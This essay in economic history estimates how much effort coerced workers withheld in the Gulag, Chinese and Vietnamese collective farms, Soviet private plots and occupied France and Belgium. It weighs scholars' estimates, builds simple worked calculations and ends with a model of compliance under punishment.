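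Under the general scale the ministry issued in 1948, prisoners earned credits as follows. The last column applies to a prisoner who worked every day at the same level.

| Output as a share of the norm | Days credited per day worked | Share of sentence served |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 111 to 120% | 0.75 | 57% |
| 121 to 135% | 1 | 50% |
| 136 to 150% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 151% or more | 2 | 33% |

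At some of the first construction sites to get credits after the war, the number of prisoners who exceeded 125 percent of their norms reportedly doubled, to more than half of all workers. Credits did not directly provide extra food, so the prisoners had not suddenly become stronger. If the reports are accurate, many had been withholding effort.

It is harder to determine how much they had held back, because the reports give only the number of people above a threshold. If a quarter of the workers moved from 100 to 126 percent, average output rose by 6.5 points, but if they moved from 124 to 126, it rose by only half a point. Credits gave foremen and prisoners another reason to cheat. Falsely reporting 121 percent instead of 100 doubled the credit, which over a ten-year sentence would free a prisoner about 20 months earlier.

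To limit cheating, administrators gave each prisoner a book for recording his credits and threatened to prosecute anyone who manipulated the figures. Ertz finds signs that cheating was less common than in the 1930s, but they come from the camp administration's own documents, and the officials who wrote those generally favored credits.

One Gulag manager's complaint is more convincing than the percentages. He said that prisoners who used to look for comfortable jobs as servants or in storerooms were now asking to move to the main work because, they said, the camp was not using their qualifications. They had previously hidden these qualifications, so the mismatch between their skills and their jobs was a form of withheld effort.

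The same incentive did nothing for prisoners too weak to reach 100 percent of the norm. Ertz thinks they were a minority after the war. At one hydroelectric construction site in late 1949, about 85 percent of eligible prisoners received at least some credits. This suggests that most were fit enough to meet the norm or had a helpful foreman. It doesn't show that credits made them work harder, since some would have met the norm anyway.

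The camps lost a lot of output from prisoners who did respond to the credits, because they were released early. A prisoner with ten years to serve who worked at 121 percent of the norm could leave after about five, having produced 6.05 years of normal output instead of the ten he would have produced at 100 percent without credits. When a camp introduces credits, total output rises at first because everyone is still there and working faster, but it falls below its old level after a year or two as people leave. Ertz calculates that planners would have had to discount future output by more than 50 percent a year for the early gain to outweigh the later loss.

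He concludes that the Gulag's leaders cared more about profitability than total output. In an invented example, a prisoner costs 90 a year to keep and guard and normally produces 100, so the camp's surplus is 10 a year, or 100 over ten years. With credits, the prisoner produces 121 a year but serves only five years, so the surplus is 31 a year, or 155 in total. The camp gets less total output from him but a larger surplus, and the courts may send a replacement.

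The prisoners who replaced those released early were often worse workers. At the Norilsk nickel complex in Siberia, the camp director lowered the thresholds in 1950, so that metalworkers could earn two days' credit toward their sentences at 121 percent of the norm instead of 151. The credits persuaded skilled prisoners to use their abilities, but according to a 1953 report, the most qualified left during 1951 and 1952, and 80 percent of the new arrivals had no qualifications.

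The ministry also began to pay prisoners wages in most camps in 1950, and soon extended them to the special camps for prisoners it considered especially dangerous. The economic historians Leonid Borodkin and Simon Ertz found that Norilsk eventually distributed material rewards among prisoners much as it did among civilian workers, according to Gregory. Khlevnyuk reports that 26 to 28 percent of prisoners on piecework missed their norms in 1951 and 1952, and that labor productivity was falling. Average output could fall even if each remaining prisoner was trying harder than before, because the best workers earned release first through credits.

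## How much output did collective farms lose to weak incentives?

China's collective farms probably produced 10 to 25 percent less than the same villagers would have produced as separate households with the same land, labor and fertilizer. The estimates come from the years after 1978, when the government let households farm for themselves and crop output rose by 42 percent in six years. Economists disagree about how much of that rise came from stronger incentives, and one re-estimate found no clear effect. Part of the loss came from bad decisions about what to plant rather than from withheld effort.

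### Work points

In a team of 30 people who share output equally, each member receives a thirtieth of any extra output she produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more day of careful weeding adds 5 kilograms of grain to the harvest. A woman who did that work on her own farm would keep all 5 kilograms, but in the team she would receive about 170 grams, so she may well prefer to rest.

Chinese communes tried to solve this problem with work points. From 1962 the basic unit was the production team, a group of about 20 to 30 neighboring households that worked the land together. A man typically earned 10 points for a full day and a woman somewhat fewer. At the end of the year the team divided its net income among the households in proportion to the points each had earned.

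Points could in principle give people a strong reason to work, as Lin (1996), in *Agricultural Development and Reform in China*, explains. A member who works harder gets a share of the larger harvest and also a larger share of everything the team earns. In the example, the extra day brings the woman this many kilograms:

5/30 + m × 10 × 29/30

Here m is the fraction of her extra effort that the team notices and rewards with points. If m is 1, she gets 9.8 kilograms, almost twice the 5 she added, because her new points reduce the value of everyone else's. If m is 0.5, she gets exactly what she added, and if m is 0.1, she gets 1.1 kilograms.

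Field work was hard to monitor. Lin points out that growing a crop takes months, covers a lot of ground and requires workers to keep switching jobs. Bad weeding shows up only at harvest, when the weather could equally be to blame for a poor crop.

*Institutions and Work Incentives in Collective Farming in Maoist China* (Li, 2018) uses interviews with 131 former team members from 16 provinces to find out how villagers worked. Many remembered slack work under time rates, which gave the same points to everyone who turned up for the same job. Weeders swept their hoes over the grass without removing it, which some villagers called "flying over the grass". People breaking up clods of earth hit each one several times while the team leader watched, but only once or twice after he left.

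For jobs with countable results, such as cutting wheat, the team could pay by the piece. People then competed to do more but often worked carelessly. An elderly villager in Hebei province estimated that four people on piece rates could do the work of five on time rates. If he was right, a team on time rates lost 20 percent of what its members could produce. Paarsch and Shearer found a similar gap among free tree planters, so coercion may have had little to do with much of this slack.

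Li thinks economists have exaggerated the shirking. Habitual slackers had trouble finding partners for group tasks, and other members could demand at a public meeting that slackers get fewer points. Slackers also lost face among neighbors and relatives they expected to live with all their lives. Several interviewees said only one or two people in a team were real shirkers.

But the same social pressure also held back the best workers. Under time rates, neighbors mocked people who worked too fast for making the others look bad. The leader could do little about this because he had more than 100 members at scattered sites, could not dismiss any of them and was related to many. Most people settled for work that was just passable. If a whole team works at the same moderate pace, nobody stands out as a shirker, so the team can lose a lot of output even if its members honestly remember only one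 or two shirkers. The interviewers also mostly chose relatives and acquaintances, and asked them about events more than 30 years earlier.

The way teams distributed grain could weaken incentives further. They handed out part of it, as much as 70 percent in some years, as rations based on the size and ages of each household. Li notes that households had to pay for these rations with their points, so a hard-working family should still have received more cash at the end of the year. But if a poor team had no cash to pay out, the family's extra points were worth little.

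### The return to household farming

According to the official story, 18 households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided up their team's land in 1978 and harvested more than 3.6 times as much grain the next year. If the whole increase came from harder work, they had been withholding over 70 percent of their effort. But Anhui had a severe drought in 1978, so much of the increase may have come from the return of normal rain. Some writers also doubt the story is true.

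The national reform gives better evidence. Under the "household responsibility system", a household contracted for a piece of collective land, delivered a fixed quota to the state and kept or sold the rest. The share of teams using the system rose from 1 percent at the end of 1979 to 98 percent at the end of 1983. Its effect on output is hard to isolate because the government also raised the average price it paid for farm products by 22 percent in 1979, and fertilizer use roughly doubled between 1978 and 1984.

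Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, used the fact that provinces switched at different speeds. He estimated a production function for 28 provinces from 1970 to 1987, in roughly this form:

ln(crop output) = b × (share of teams that had switched) + inputs + province effect + year effect + error

The inputs are land, labor, fertilizer, and the power of tractors and draft animals. The province and year effects serve the same purpose as in the study of Russian emancipation. Lin's estimate of b was 0.19, which means that a province where every team had switched produced 21 percent more from the same inputs (e^0.19 = 1.21). This is half of the 42 percent growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984, and Lin also attributes about half of that growth to the change. The estimate implies that teams had been producing 17 percent less than their potential output (1 − 1/1.21).

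McMillan, Whalley and Zhu (1989), in *The Impact of China's Economic Reforms on Agricultural Productivity Growth*, attributed a little over three-quarters of the growth in productivity to the new payment system and the rest to higher prices. Lin's estimate of half is a share of the growth in output, part of which came from fertilizer and other inputs. In an earlier version of their work, *Incentive Effects of Price Rises and Payment-System Changes* (1987), McMillan and colleagues put the payment system's share of output growth at only about 40 percent.

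The 1987 version also shows how McMillan and colleagues separated incentives from prices. In their model, a peasant weighs the discomfort of working harder against what she will earn, which depends on the price of grain multiplied by the fraction of her extra output that she keeps. Doubling the price therefore affects her effort as much as doubling the fraction. In 1979 prices rose sharply while most teams carried on as before, and productivity rose by 4 percent. They used this response to calculate how much of the later growth higher prices could explain, and attributed the rest to incentives.

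They calculate that peasants in 1978 worked as if they kept 30 percent of what they added to output. The woman in the example would get 1.5 of her 5 kilograms, which is what the team would give her if it noticed about 14 percent of her extra effort. Without the price rises, productivity would have grown by 28 percent instead of 37 percent between 1978 and 1984. This implies that the communes lost 22 percent of potential output (1 − 1/1.28).

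Effort must have fallen short by more than output did, because land and fertilizer also contribute to the harvest. McMillan and colleagues put the quality of labor in 1978 at about 60 percent of its 1984 level, but low prices also discouraged effort in 1978. With the price effect removed, their formulas give about two-thirds, so communal farming alone would have reduced effective labor by about a third.

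These estimates depend on how the 1979 harvest responded to higher prices. If peasants generally respond more strongly to rewards than the 1979 figures suggest, prices explain more of the growth and incentives less. In one alternative that McMillan and colleagues tried, the share of growth attributed to incentives falls to 40 percent, and the implied output loss falls to 13 percent.

The choice of final year matters just as much, because half of the total gain in productivity came in 1984. If the comparison stopped in 1983, the same method would give an implied loss of 10 percent. Including 1984 is reasonable, since it was the first full year in which nearly everyone farmed by household, but a single excellent harvest could have inflated the result.

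### Seed, irrigation and timing

Critics of these estimates give the communes more credit for the growth that followed them. Gao (2017) points out that Chinese farming already relied on chemical fertilizer and other modern inputs by 1978, and farmers had been adopting high-yielding rice and wheat since the 1960s. The political scientist Joshua Eisenman argued in *Red China's Green Revolution* (2018) that the communes had modernized agriculture and that leaders abolished them for political reasons. *The Evolution of Intersectoral Financial Relations between Industry and Agriculture* (Lyu 2026) finds that budget spending in support of agriculture gradually increased after the early 1960s, which fits this account, but it does not estimate the effect of decollectivization.

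Lin's estimate may credit the reforms with gains that came from new seed, which can raise yields without any change in the measured inputs and which provinces adopted at different speeds. Fertilizer is a weaker objection because Lin included it among his inputs. Fan and Pardey, in *Role of Inputs, Institutions, and Technical Innovations in Stimulating Growth*, added a measure of agricultural research to similar data and concluded that earlier studies had overstated the direct effect of the reforms, though it was still significant.

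Sun and Chen review many other estimates in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*. Huang and Rozelle attributed 30 percent of the growth in rice yields to institutional reform and almost 40 percent to new technology. In a 1992 dissertation, Carol Carolus attributed at most 20 percent of the increase in crop value to household farming. Applied to Lin's total growth of 42 percent, her limit implies a loss of at most 8 percent under the communes.

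The economist Chris Bramall complained that Lin had ignored the weather and the delayed benefits of irrigation works the collectives had built. He also compared counties in Sichuan province and found that grain yields grew no faster where teams broke up early than where they broke up late. Sun and Chen think this may be because the government at first allowed only poor and remote places to try household farming, and these perhaps had less to gain.

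Carl Riskin suspected that some of the reported growth was not real. Teams had underreported their harvests to reduce what they owed the state, so when there was less reason to hide grain, recorded output could rise without anyone growing more.

The most damaging criticism is that Lin compared each year's harvest with the share of teams that had switched to household farming by the end of that year. If a team switched in November, grain it had already harvested as a collective could be credited to household farming. In 2012 Zhun Xu repeated the analysis with the previous year's share of household farming, and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

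Sun and Chen tried to answer Xu. They also used the previous year's share, and added irrigation and weather to the equation. Provinces did not switch at random, so Sun and Chen used only the part of the switch predictable from the previous year's droughts and floods, because bad weather had pushed villages toward household farming. Their estimates of the effect, 0.27 to 0.30 for the previous year's share, are larger than Lin's and correspond to 31 to 35 percent more output.

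But Sun and Chen had to drop Lin's year effects to get these results. The switch to household farming happened so quickly across the country that the calendar year alone explains 93 percent of its variation, and with year effects included, the weather could predict almost none of what remained. Without year effects, the estimates may include gains from other nationwide improvements in the same years, such as better seed. Sun and Chen included national price indexes and, in some versions, a steady time trend, but neither would fully account for these improvements. The higher estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that corresponds to a loss of 3 to 43 percent under the communes.

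| Estimate | Output gain from household farming | Implied loss in teams |
|---|---|---|
| Carolus, upper limit | 8% | 8% |
| McMillan and colleagues, stronger response to rewards | 15% | 13% |
| Lin | 21% | 17% |
| McMillan and colleagues, main estimate | 28% | 22% |
| Sun and Chen, without time trend | 31% | 23% |
| Sun and Chen, with time trend | 35% | 26% |

Grain output stagnated after 1984, when every village had household farming. Critics also cite this against an incentive effect, but it is not a strong argument, because if people go from working at two-thirds of their capacity to full capacity, the extra effort raises output only once.

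Political pressure to switch to household farming may make Lin's estimate more believable. A critical article in Monthly Review describes how officials pushed reluctant provinces to switch. In Zhejiang, the share of teams that had switched rose from less than 40 percent in June 1982 to more than 90 percent by April 1983, after a series of meetings for officials. If provinces switched when Beijing pressed them, rather than when they expected to gain most, their timing is closer to that of a fair experiment, and the speed of the switch is poor evidence of how much villagers disliked the teams.

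### How much of the loss was withheld effort?

The implied losses include more than slow or careless work. McMillan and colleagues define effort to include enterprise and the freedom to move to more useful tasks. They also acknowledge that their method would count a better match of crops to land as greater effort. Before the reform, each region had to grow its own grain even where cotton or fruit would have done better.

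Supervision also used up labor. Xiao-yuan Dong and Gregory Dow estimated that monitoring took 10 to 20 percent of the teams' labor time. When households took over, they could spend most of that time farming, so output could rise even if nobody worked harder.

Sun and Chen's estimates also suggest that lack of exertion was not the main problem. They imply that 10 percent more farm labor raises output by only about 1.3 percent, presumably because the land already had plenty of workers. If working harder had the same effect as adding people, effort would have had to increase more than fourfold to produce Lin's gain of 21 percent. This is not credible, so either the equation understates the value of labor or the gain came mostly from care, timing and better decisions. Both are possible, since provincial statistics count people, not the hours they worked.

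The share of the loss due to coercion is even harder to estimate. Lin argued in 1990 that China's collectives worked tolerably well while members could leave, because hard workers could threaten to quit if others slacked. In his view, members could no longer make that threat once they lost the right to leave in 1958, and this helped cause the collapse in farm output that followed. If so, a voluntary collective would have lost much less than a coerced one. But James Kung found little evidence that peasants had really been free to leave before 1958. The years after 1958 are also a bad test of incentives, because commune leaders set absurd targets and starvation soon weakened the workers.

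### Vietnam

Vietnam changed its incentives in stages. From 1981, cooperatives contracted with households to tend particular rice fields and let them keep what they grew above a quota, while the cooperative still organized some of the work. Pingali and Xuan (1992), in *Vietnam*, found that this raised productivity, but rice output still grew more slowly than the population.

In 1988 the Communist Party's Resolution 10 went further by obliging cooperatives to contract land to households for 15 years for annual crops, as *Exiting from Collective Agriculture* explains. *Productivity, net returns, and efficiency*, by Kompas, Che and colleagues, covers rice farming from 1985 to 2006 and finds considerable gains in total factor productivity in the main growing areas, followed by a slowdown.

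As in China, output in Vietnam rose after households gained control and grew more slowly later. This doesn't give a comparable estimate of the loss under the collectives, because Vietnam also freed its markets in the late 1980s, and better rice prices gave households a second reason to grow more. The disappointing growth after 1981 doesn't prove that incentives were unimportant, since households may have held back if they expected the cooperative to raise their quotas (the ratchet effect).

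### Soviet private plots

Western writers often illustrated the failure of Soviet collective farming by claiming that private plots took up about 3 percent of the farmland but produced about a quarter of the output. If both figures are right, a hectare of private plot produced almost 11 times as much as a hectare of collective land (25/3 divided by 75/97). This gap alone does not prove that farmers worked for themselves and did almost nothing for the collective.

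The comparison greatly exaggerates the gap in effort, first because the crops were different. Households used their plots for potatoes, vegetables, fruit and animals, while the collective fields grew mostly grain and fodder. A hectare of vegetables is worth far more than a hectare of wheat under any system of ownership. Chinese households under the communes also used their plots for vegetables, tobacco and feed for chickens and pigs, according to McMillan and colleagues.

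The plots also depended on the collective. A household's cow ate hay and grain from the collective fields, which the household had received as pay, bought cheaply or stolen. Her milk counted as private output even though most of the land that fed her was collective. If 5 of the plots' 25 units of output were the value of this fodder, the plots' output per hectare would fall from 11 times that of the collective fields to 8 times.

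Above all, families put a great deal of labor into very little land. Grandparents, children and women coming home from the collective fields all worked on the plot. If the plots took up 30 percent of all farm labor, they would have produced 20 units after the fodder correction, while the collective produced 80 units with the other 70 percent. Output per hour on the plots would be only 58 percent of that on the collective, even though people were working for themselves. The collective had the tractors, so this doesn't mean people worked less hard at home.

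A fairer test would compare the same crop on both kinds of land and count the hours, manure and machinery used. Even then, it would measure how farmers divided their effort between the two, not how much they withheld in total. If a woman saved her strength in the collective beet field so that she could dig her own potatoes in the evening, the state lost some beets, but her potatoes made up for part of that loss in the country's total output.

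## How much did workers in occupied countries hold back?

Workers in occupied western Europe probably held back some effort during the Second World War, but not enough to stop Germany from taking about a third of what France produced. In Belgium's coal mines, output per worker-day fell by about 24 percent between 1940 and 1943. Hunger, inexperience and a longer working year could explain most of that fall. In 1945, after the occupation had ended, Belgian miners produced even less per day than in 1943.

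Most workers in occupied countries lived at home, unlike those Germany deported. Besides working slowly, they could therefore withhold labor by staying away, searching the countryside for food or producing for the black market.

### What Germany took

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argued that a ruthless invader can exploit a modern industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Some writers on war have assumed instead that conquering such a country no longer pays, because nationalism makes its people too hard to exploit. In Liberman's view, economic development helps the occupier because people with more to lose can be pressured in more ways. He expected conquest to fail where the occupier lacked the will to be ruthless, had too little time or had seized a poor country. His conservative estimate was that a conquered country is worth half as much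 economically as a committed ally.

France is the largest test of this claim. By Liberman's figures, it supplied about half of the income Germany extracted from occupied western Europe, although the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway gave up larger shares of their own income. Germany charged France far more than the occupation cost and spent the surplus on weapons and other goods. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares these payments with French GDP.

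| Year | Payments to Germany, billion francs | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The occupation began partway through 1940 and ended partway through 1944. Adjusted for inflation, France's payments to Germany add up to 111 percent of its 1939 GDP, or about 27 percent for each year of occupation. The total excludes what the Germans looted, mostly in 1940. In a 2008 version of the work, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly (2008), Occhino and colleagues conclude that this was probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact."

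The percentages are somewhat too high because official GDP omits the black market. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, reports estimates that the black market amounted to as much as 15 to 20 percent of GDP. Correcting for this lowers the 1942 share from 37 percent to 31 or 32 percent.

The major economies devoted 50 to 70 percent of their national incomes to the war, according to Broadberry and Harrison in *The Economics of the Second World War*. If a committed ally did the same, France in 1942 was worth between 44 and 64 percent as much to Germany as an ally of its size, so Liberman's estimate of half is about right. His estimate may be a little high, since the Germans at first could not spend all the money they received.

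Germany's empire as a whole was much less profitable. Broadberry and Harrison summarize a chapter by the historian Hein Klemann, who found that the occupied economies were together about twice the size of Germany's but covered less than 30 percent of its war spending. Relative to their size, they therefore contributed about a fifth as much as Germany itself (about 15 percent of the spending for each Germany-sized amount of output, against Germany's 70 percent). But Klemann includes Poland and the occupied Soviet Union, which were poorer and where the Germans destroyed a great deal, so his figures do not refute Liberman's claim about industrial societies.

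Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* similarly puts the foreign share of Germany's war costs at a quarter to a third. Tooze's *Chartbook 186 Solicitous dictatorship* describes the historian Götz Aly's claim that plunder paid for 70 percent, but Aly's total also includes property taken from Jews in Germany and Austria.

France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Scherner and White attribute such differences among the richer countries to politics, so Denmark's smaller share is not evidence that Danish workers held back far more than French ones.

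### Lower output and the French economy

A high rate of extraction is poor evidence that people worked hard, because it only shows how much of their output Germany took. Germany demanded a daily sum from France of 400 million francs in 1940, 300 million from May 1941 and 500 million later in the war. If French workers slowed down, France still owed the same amount, so French consumers were likely to bear much of the loss.

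French workers had little energy to spare. Official rations fell from 2,500 Calories a day in 1939 to a low of 1,200, according to White. That is less than volunteers ate during the starvation phase of the Minnesota experiment, although many French people could buy extra food on the black market.

French GDP in 1943 was about 25 percent below its prewar level. Liberman blamed the wartime decline on shortages of raw materials, not on active or passive resistance. Missing workers must also have played a part. According to White's figures, the number of people in productive work fell 14 percent, from 16.4 million in 1938 to 14.1 million after the defeat, because France lost territory and Germany kept 1.2 million prisoners of war. The later labor draft reduced the number further.

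If hidden production added 15 percent to official output in 1943, actual output was about 86 percent of the prewar level (0.75 × 1.15), so output per worker had hardly changed. This is surprisingly high for a country short of food, coal and spare parts, and White warns that the GDP figures are fragile. But it shows that official output could have fallen without a widespread go-slow, because people such as farmers who sold pigs secretly could work as hard as before without producing for the Germans.

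Idle factories are not good evidence of unwillingness to work either, because many people who produced nothing in late 1940 were looking for jobs. In the prefects' reports collected in Viet's *Extraits des synthèses mensuelles des rapports des préfets de Vichy*, unemployment was the main labor problem in the first months after France's defeat.

### Coal in occupied Belgium

Output per worker is easier to calculate for Belgian coal because the government kept counting tonnes, workers and days throughout the occupation. The table uses figures from the Administration des Mines' *Statistique des Industries extractives et métallurgiques et des appareils à vapeur*. Germany invaded in May 1940, and the Allies liberated most of the country in September 1944.

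| Year | Workers | Days of extraction | Tonnes per worker per year | Tonnes per worker-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 117,000 | 278 | 218 | 0.78 |
| 1941 | 125,000 | 296 | 213 | 0.72 |
| 1942 | 122,000 | 313 | 206 | 0.66 |
| 1943 | 122,000 | 325 | 194 | 0.60 |
| 1944 | 98,000 | 273 | 139 | 0.51 |
| 1945 | 100,000 | 283 | 158 | 0.56 |

Between 1940 and 1943, daily output per worker fell by 24 percent, but total output fell by only 7 percent, mostly because the mines operated on 17 percent more days. The extra working days probably also lowered daily output, since tired and underfed men had less time to recover.

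Absence cannot explain the fall in the last column, because the mines counted only the workers who turned up.

Changes in the workforce caused part of the decline. The share of miners who cut coal, rather than hauling it or working on the surface, fell from 13.5 to 12.9 percent. If output depended on the number of cutters, this alone would have lowered daily output per worker by about 5 percent.

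New miners probably lowered output per worker further. In the Campine, Belgium's newer northeastern coalfield, the workforce grew by almost half between 1940 and 1943, and daily output per worker fell by about 35 percent. In the older southern coalfields, where the workforce shrank slightly, output per worker fell by 21 percent. Inexperience explains this difference more naturally than stronger resistance in the Campine does, though the figures can't rule that out.

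In 1941 the German military administration in Brussels, which also governed the two northernmost French departments, blamed hunger for low output. It warned Berlin that workers' physical strength was running out and that it was illusory to expect more output without larger rations, according to its reports in Dejonghe (1987), *Chronique de la grève des mineurs du Nord/Pas-de-Calais*.

Belgian miners in 1943 produced about 80 percent as much per day as in 1940, after adjusting for the smaller share of cutters. If hunger, inexperience and worn equipment reduced what they could produce by 20 percent, they were withholding no more effort than before. If the reduction was only 10 percent, their effort had fallen by about 11 percent.

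The figures for 1945 suggest that patriotic go-slows were not the main cause. The occupiers had left, so miners no longer had a reason to deny Germany coal, but output per worker-day was still 7 percent lower than in 1943. Hunger and worn-out mines could have continued to hold output down. German prisoners of war now made up some of the workforce, which must have lowered the average. But if a fifth of the miners had been prisoners and had produced as little as Jopp's prisoners in the Ruhr, the others would still have produced only 0.65 tonnes a day, well below the 1940 level.

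Effort is harder to measure in arms factories than in mines because the factories' products kept changing. The Prague factory that built light tanks for the German army later built tank destroyers, so the number of vehicles per worker is a poor measure of effort. In 1941 and 1942, the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich gave Czech armaments workers extra rations while his courts had hundreds of people executed. Any later rise in output could have come from better food or from fear.

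### The miners' strike of 1941

Miners in northern France openly refused to work in the spring of 1941. On 27 May, a foreman at a Dourges company pit insisted that the men work in teams he had chosen, under a new system of team pay. They stopped work and persuaded others to join them, and by eleven in the morning the pit was raising no coal. Communist organizers spread the strike across the coalfield, with demands for food, soap and higher wages. By 4 June, 80 percent of the miners were on strike.

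The German army sent troops, and special courts sentenced strikers to hard labor. Women took over the picketing after soldiers occupied the pitheads. The Germans stopped special rations for strikers, delayed the pay miners had already earned, and banned strikers from receiving unemployment relief or being hired elsewhere. Shopkeepers began to refuse credit. The strike was over by 10 June, and the Germans deported many of the people they had arrested.

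The usual estimate of the loss is 500,000 tonnes. *The Nord-Pas-de-Calais miners' strike, 1941*, an activist account, presents this as the amount Germany lost to the strike. Dejonghe gives it as an estimate of the likely deficit in early June, when most of the miners were still on strike, so it was not a final count.

The daily strike figures make a smaller loss more likely. With rough guesses for missing entries, they add up to about 450,000 lost worker-days. If the French miners normally produced 0.72 tonnes a day, like the Belgians in 1941, the strikers would have dug about 325,000 tonnes. The actual loss could have been larger, because the men who stayed at work could not produce normally in a half-empty mine, and because the German counts left out miners who went underground but refused to work.

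Even a loss of 500,000 tonnes was less than 2 percent of what about 124,000 miners would have produced in a year at the Belgian rate. The loss still caused alarm because France had almost no coal to spare. Within days the authorities had to cut the gas supply in Paris, and some industries received no coal at all. Railways and power stations had enough coal for about a month.

In Belgium, more than 7,000 miners struck for food from 17 to 24 May and returned only after winning some concessions. At 0.72 tonnes per miner per day, the mines can't have lost more than about 35,000 tonnes.

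Slower work could have reduced coal output much more than these strikes did. If Belgian miners had produced as much per day in 1943 as in 1940, they would have dug over 7 million more tonnes that year. If withheld effort caused just a tenth of this shortfall, Germany lost more coal to it than to the great strike in France, and the authorities would have found it much harder to identify and arrest those responsible.

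### The Ruhr in 1923

The French miners had no strike fund that could support them for months, but in the Ruhr in 1923 the German government paid people to refuse to work for an occupier. France and Belgium had sent troops into the coalfield on 11 January, after Germany fell behind on the coal and timber it owed as reparations for the First World War. The German government told officials, railwaymen and miners not to cooperate, supported those who lost their wages and compensated firms.

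In January and February, the occupiers got far less coal than Germany had been delivering before they arrived. They could seize the coal heaped beside the mines but had too few people to load and move it. In the spring they brought in French and Belgian railway staff, and during the year they expelled well over 100,000 German officials, railwaymen and their relatives. By the summer they were removing more coal and coke, much of it from existing stocks.

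The refusal hurt Germany even more. Its hard coal output fell by about half in 1923, and it had to buy British coal with scarce foreign currency. The government paid for the resistance largely by printing money, which turned severe inflation into hyperinflation. A dollar cost about 18,000 marks on average in January and almost 100 million in September.

On 26 September the new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called off the resistance. In November the mine owners agreed to deliver coal to the occupiers and pay them a tax. The historian Sally Marks concluded that the occupation made a profit overall, probably mainly because of these later deliveries. The last troops left the Ruhr in 1925, after an international agreement reduced Germany's annual reparations.

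This outcome partly supports Liberman. The occupiers eventually got their coal even though most of the population refused to cooperate. But it took most of a year, and it might have taken longer if Germany's currency had been sound. The refusal also depended on a government outside the occupied area that could keep paying people. The French miners had no such support in 1941. The collaborating government at Vichy wanted them back at work, and they held out for only two weeks.

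### Resistance memoirs and production records

After 1945, workers and employers who had supplied Germany had good reasons to present low output as resistance. Scherner and White explain that economic collaboration became taboo in many liberated countries. In Denmark, people kept quiet about the good profits firms had made during the occupation.

Historians can test the larger claims against production records. A memoir's claim that Belgian miners usually did half their normal work would contradict the records, because daily output had fallen by only 24 percent by 1943. A claim that they held back a tenth would fit the records, but the records wouldn't prove it.

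Workers' motives can be unclear even when the lost output is certain. The miners who struck in 1941 wanted soap and bread as well as to oppose Germany, though later accounts often treat the strike as a patriotic act. Dejonghe thinks it is artificial to separate the two motives. Apart from symbolic stoppages of a few hours, he finds only one purely patriotic strike during the war. It came at the liberation, when the Germans were already leaving and the workers knew they would be paid for the time.

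Factory reports are even less help with small go-slows. If a foreman blamed a bad week on missing coal, he may have been telling the truth or protecting his men. The Germans would have had to check the coal deliveries to find out, and even a real shortage could have hidden some slow work.

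## Why do the losses differ so much between systems?

Coerced workers came closest to matching free workers' output, or exceeded it, when they had enough to eat and did simple work that an overseer could watch. They fell furthest behind when they did skilled work on short rations. Theories of incentives explain part of this pattern, but they assume that workers could do more if they chose to. Hunger and lack of training probably account for most of the lowest output figures.

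The table lists the main estimates. Rows marked with an asterisk are not comparable with the others because they measure something other than a coerced worker's output relative to a free worker's on similar work.

| Workers | Compared with | Measure | Relative productivity | Method | Possible withheld effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaves on cotton plantations with 50 or more slaves | Free farms in the cotton counties | Output per worker per year | 1.18 | Census averages | Unknown |
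| Slaves on gang plantations* | Free southern farms | Total factor productivity | 1.39 | Production functions | Unknown |
| Slaves hired by army forts* | Free workers in the same jobs | Cost to the army | 0.82 to 1.00 | Rental prices | 0 to 18% |
| French prisoners of war on German farms | German civilians | Output per worker | 0.80 to 0.90 | Probably employers' reports | About 11% |
| Soviet prisoners of war in Germany | German civilians | Output per worker | 0.45 to 0.60 | Probably employers' reports | 5 to 23% |
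| Prisoners of war in the Ruhr, First World War | Regular miners | Coal per worker | 0.32 | Treatment-effects models | 5 to 22% |
| Russian serfs* | The same peasants after 1861 | Grain harvested per grain sown | About 0.75 | Difference-in-differences | Up to 25% |
| Chinese production teams* | Household farming | Crops from the same inputs | 0.74 to 0.92 | Mostly production functions | Up to 26% |
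| Belgian miners in 1943* | Belgian miners in 1940 | Coal per worker-day | 0.76 | Official statistics | 0 to 11% |

The last column gives withheld effort as a share of what the workers could have produced. For the prisoners of war and the Belgian miners, this share depends on guesses about the effects of hunger and training. For the serfs and the Chinese teams, the upper limit is the whole shortfall, which also includes losses from bad decisions about what to plant. The Gulag is missing because there is no reliable comparison with free workers, and English labor services are missing because the only close comparison covers a single manor.

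Among the unmarked rows, the highest relative productivity is almost four times the lowest. The estimates of withheld effort vary much less, and none exceeds about a quarter. If these estimates are roughly right, workers in very different systems held back similar shares of what they could do, and most of the variation in output had other causes.

### When a worker complies

A worker who fears punishment will work at full pace if

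q × F > c

q is the probability that the overseer catches her if she slacks, F is how bad the punishment would be for her, and c is how much the extra effort tires her and cuts into her rest. F also includes any reward she would lose by slacking.

Suppose that, on a scale of harm to a worker, working at full pace rates 3 and a beating rates 20. If the overseer catches one slacker in five, the expected harm from slacking is 4 (0.2 × 20), so she works. In a distant field where he catches only one in ten, the expected harm is 2, so she slacks. The overseer can get her to work again by raising her chance of being caught above 15 percent (3/20) or by threatening something much worse than a beating.

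Overseers also punish people who were working hard. A worker's incentive therefore depends on how much working hard lowers her risk of punishment. If the overseer catches and beats one slacker in five but also beats one hard worker in ten by mistake, working hard lowers her risk by only 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.1. She gains 2 from that reduction, which is too little to make the effort worthwhile.

Hunger weakens the threat of punishment in two ways. Extra effort now wears down her body, so its burden may rise from 3 to 6, and an overseer who catches one slacker in five no longer frightens her enough to make her work. If she becomes too weak to meet the norm, working harder doesn't reduce her risk of punishment, so no punishment, however cruel, gives her a reason to do it. This may be why Jopp found that violence was not a powerful incentive in the Ruhr mines.

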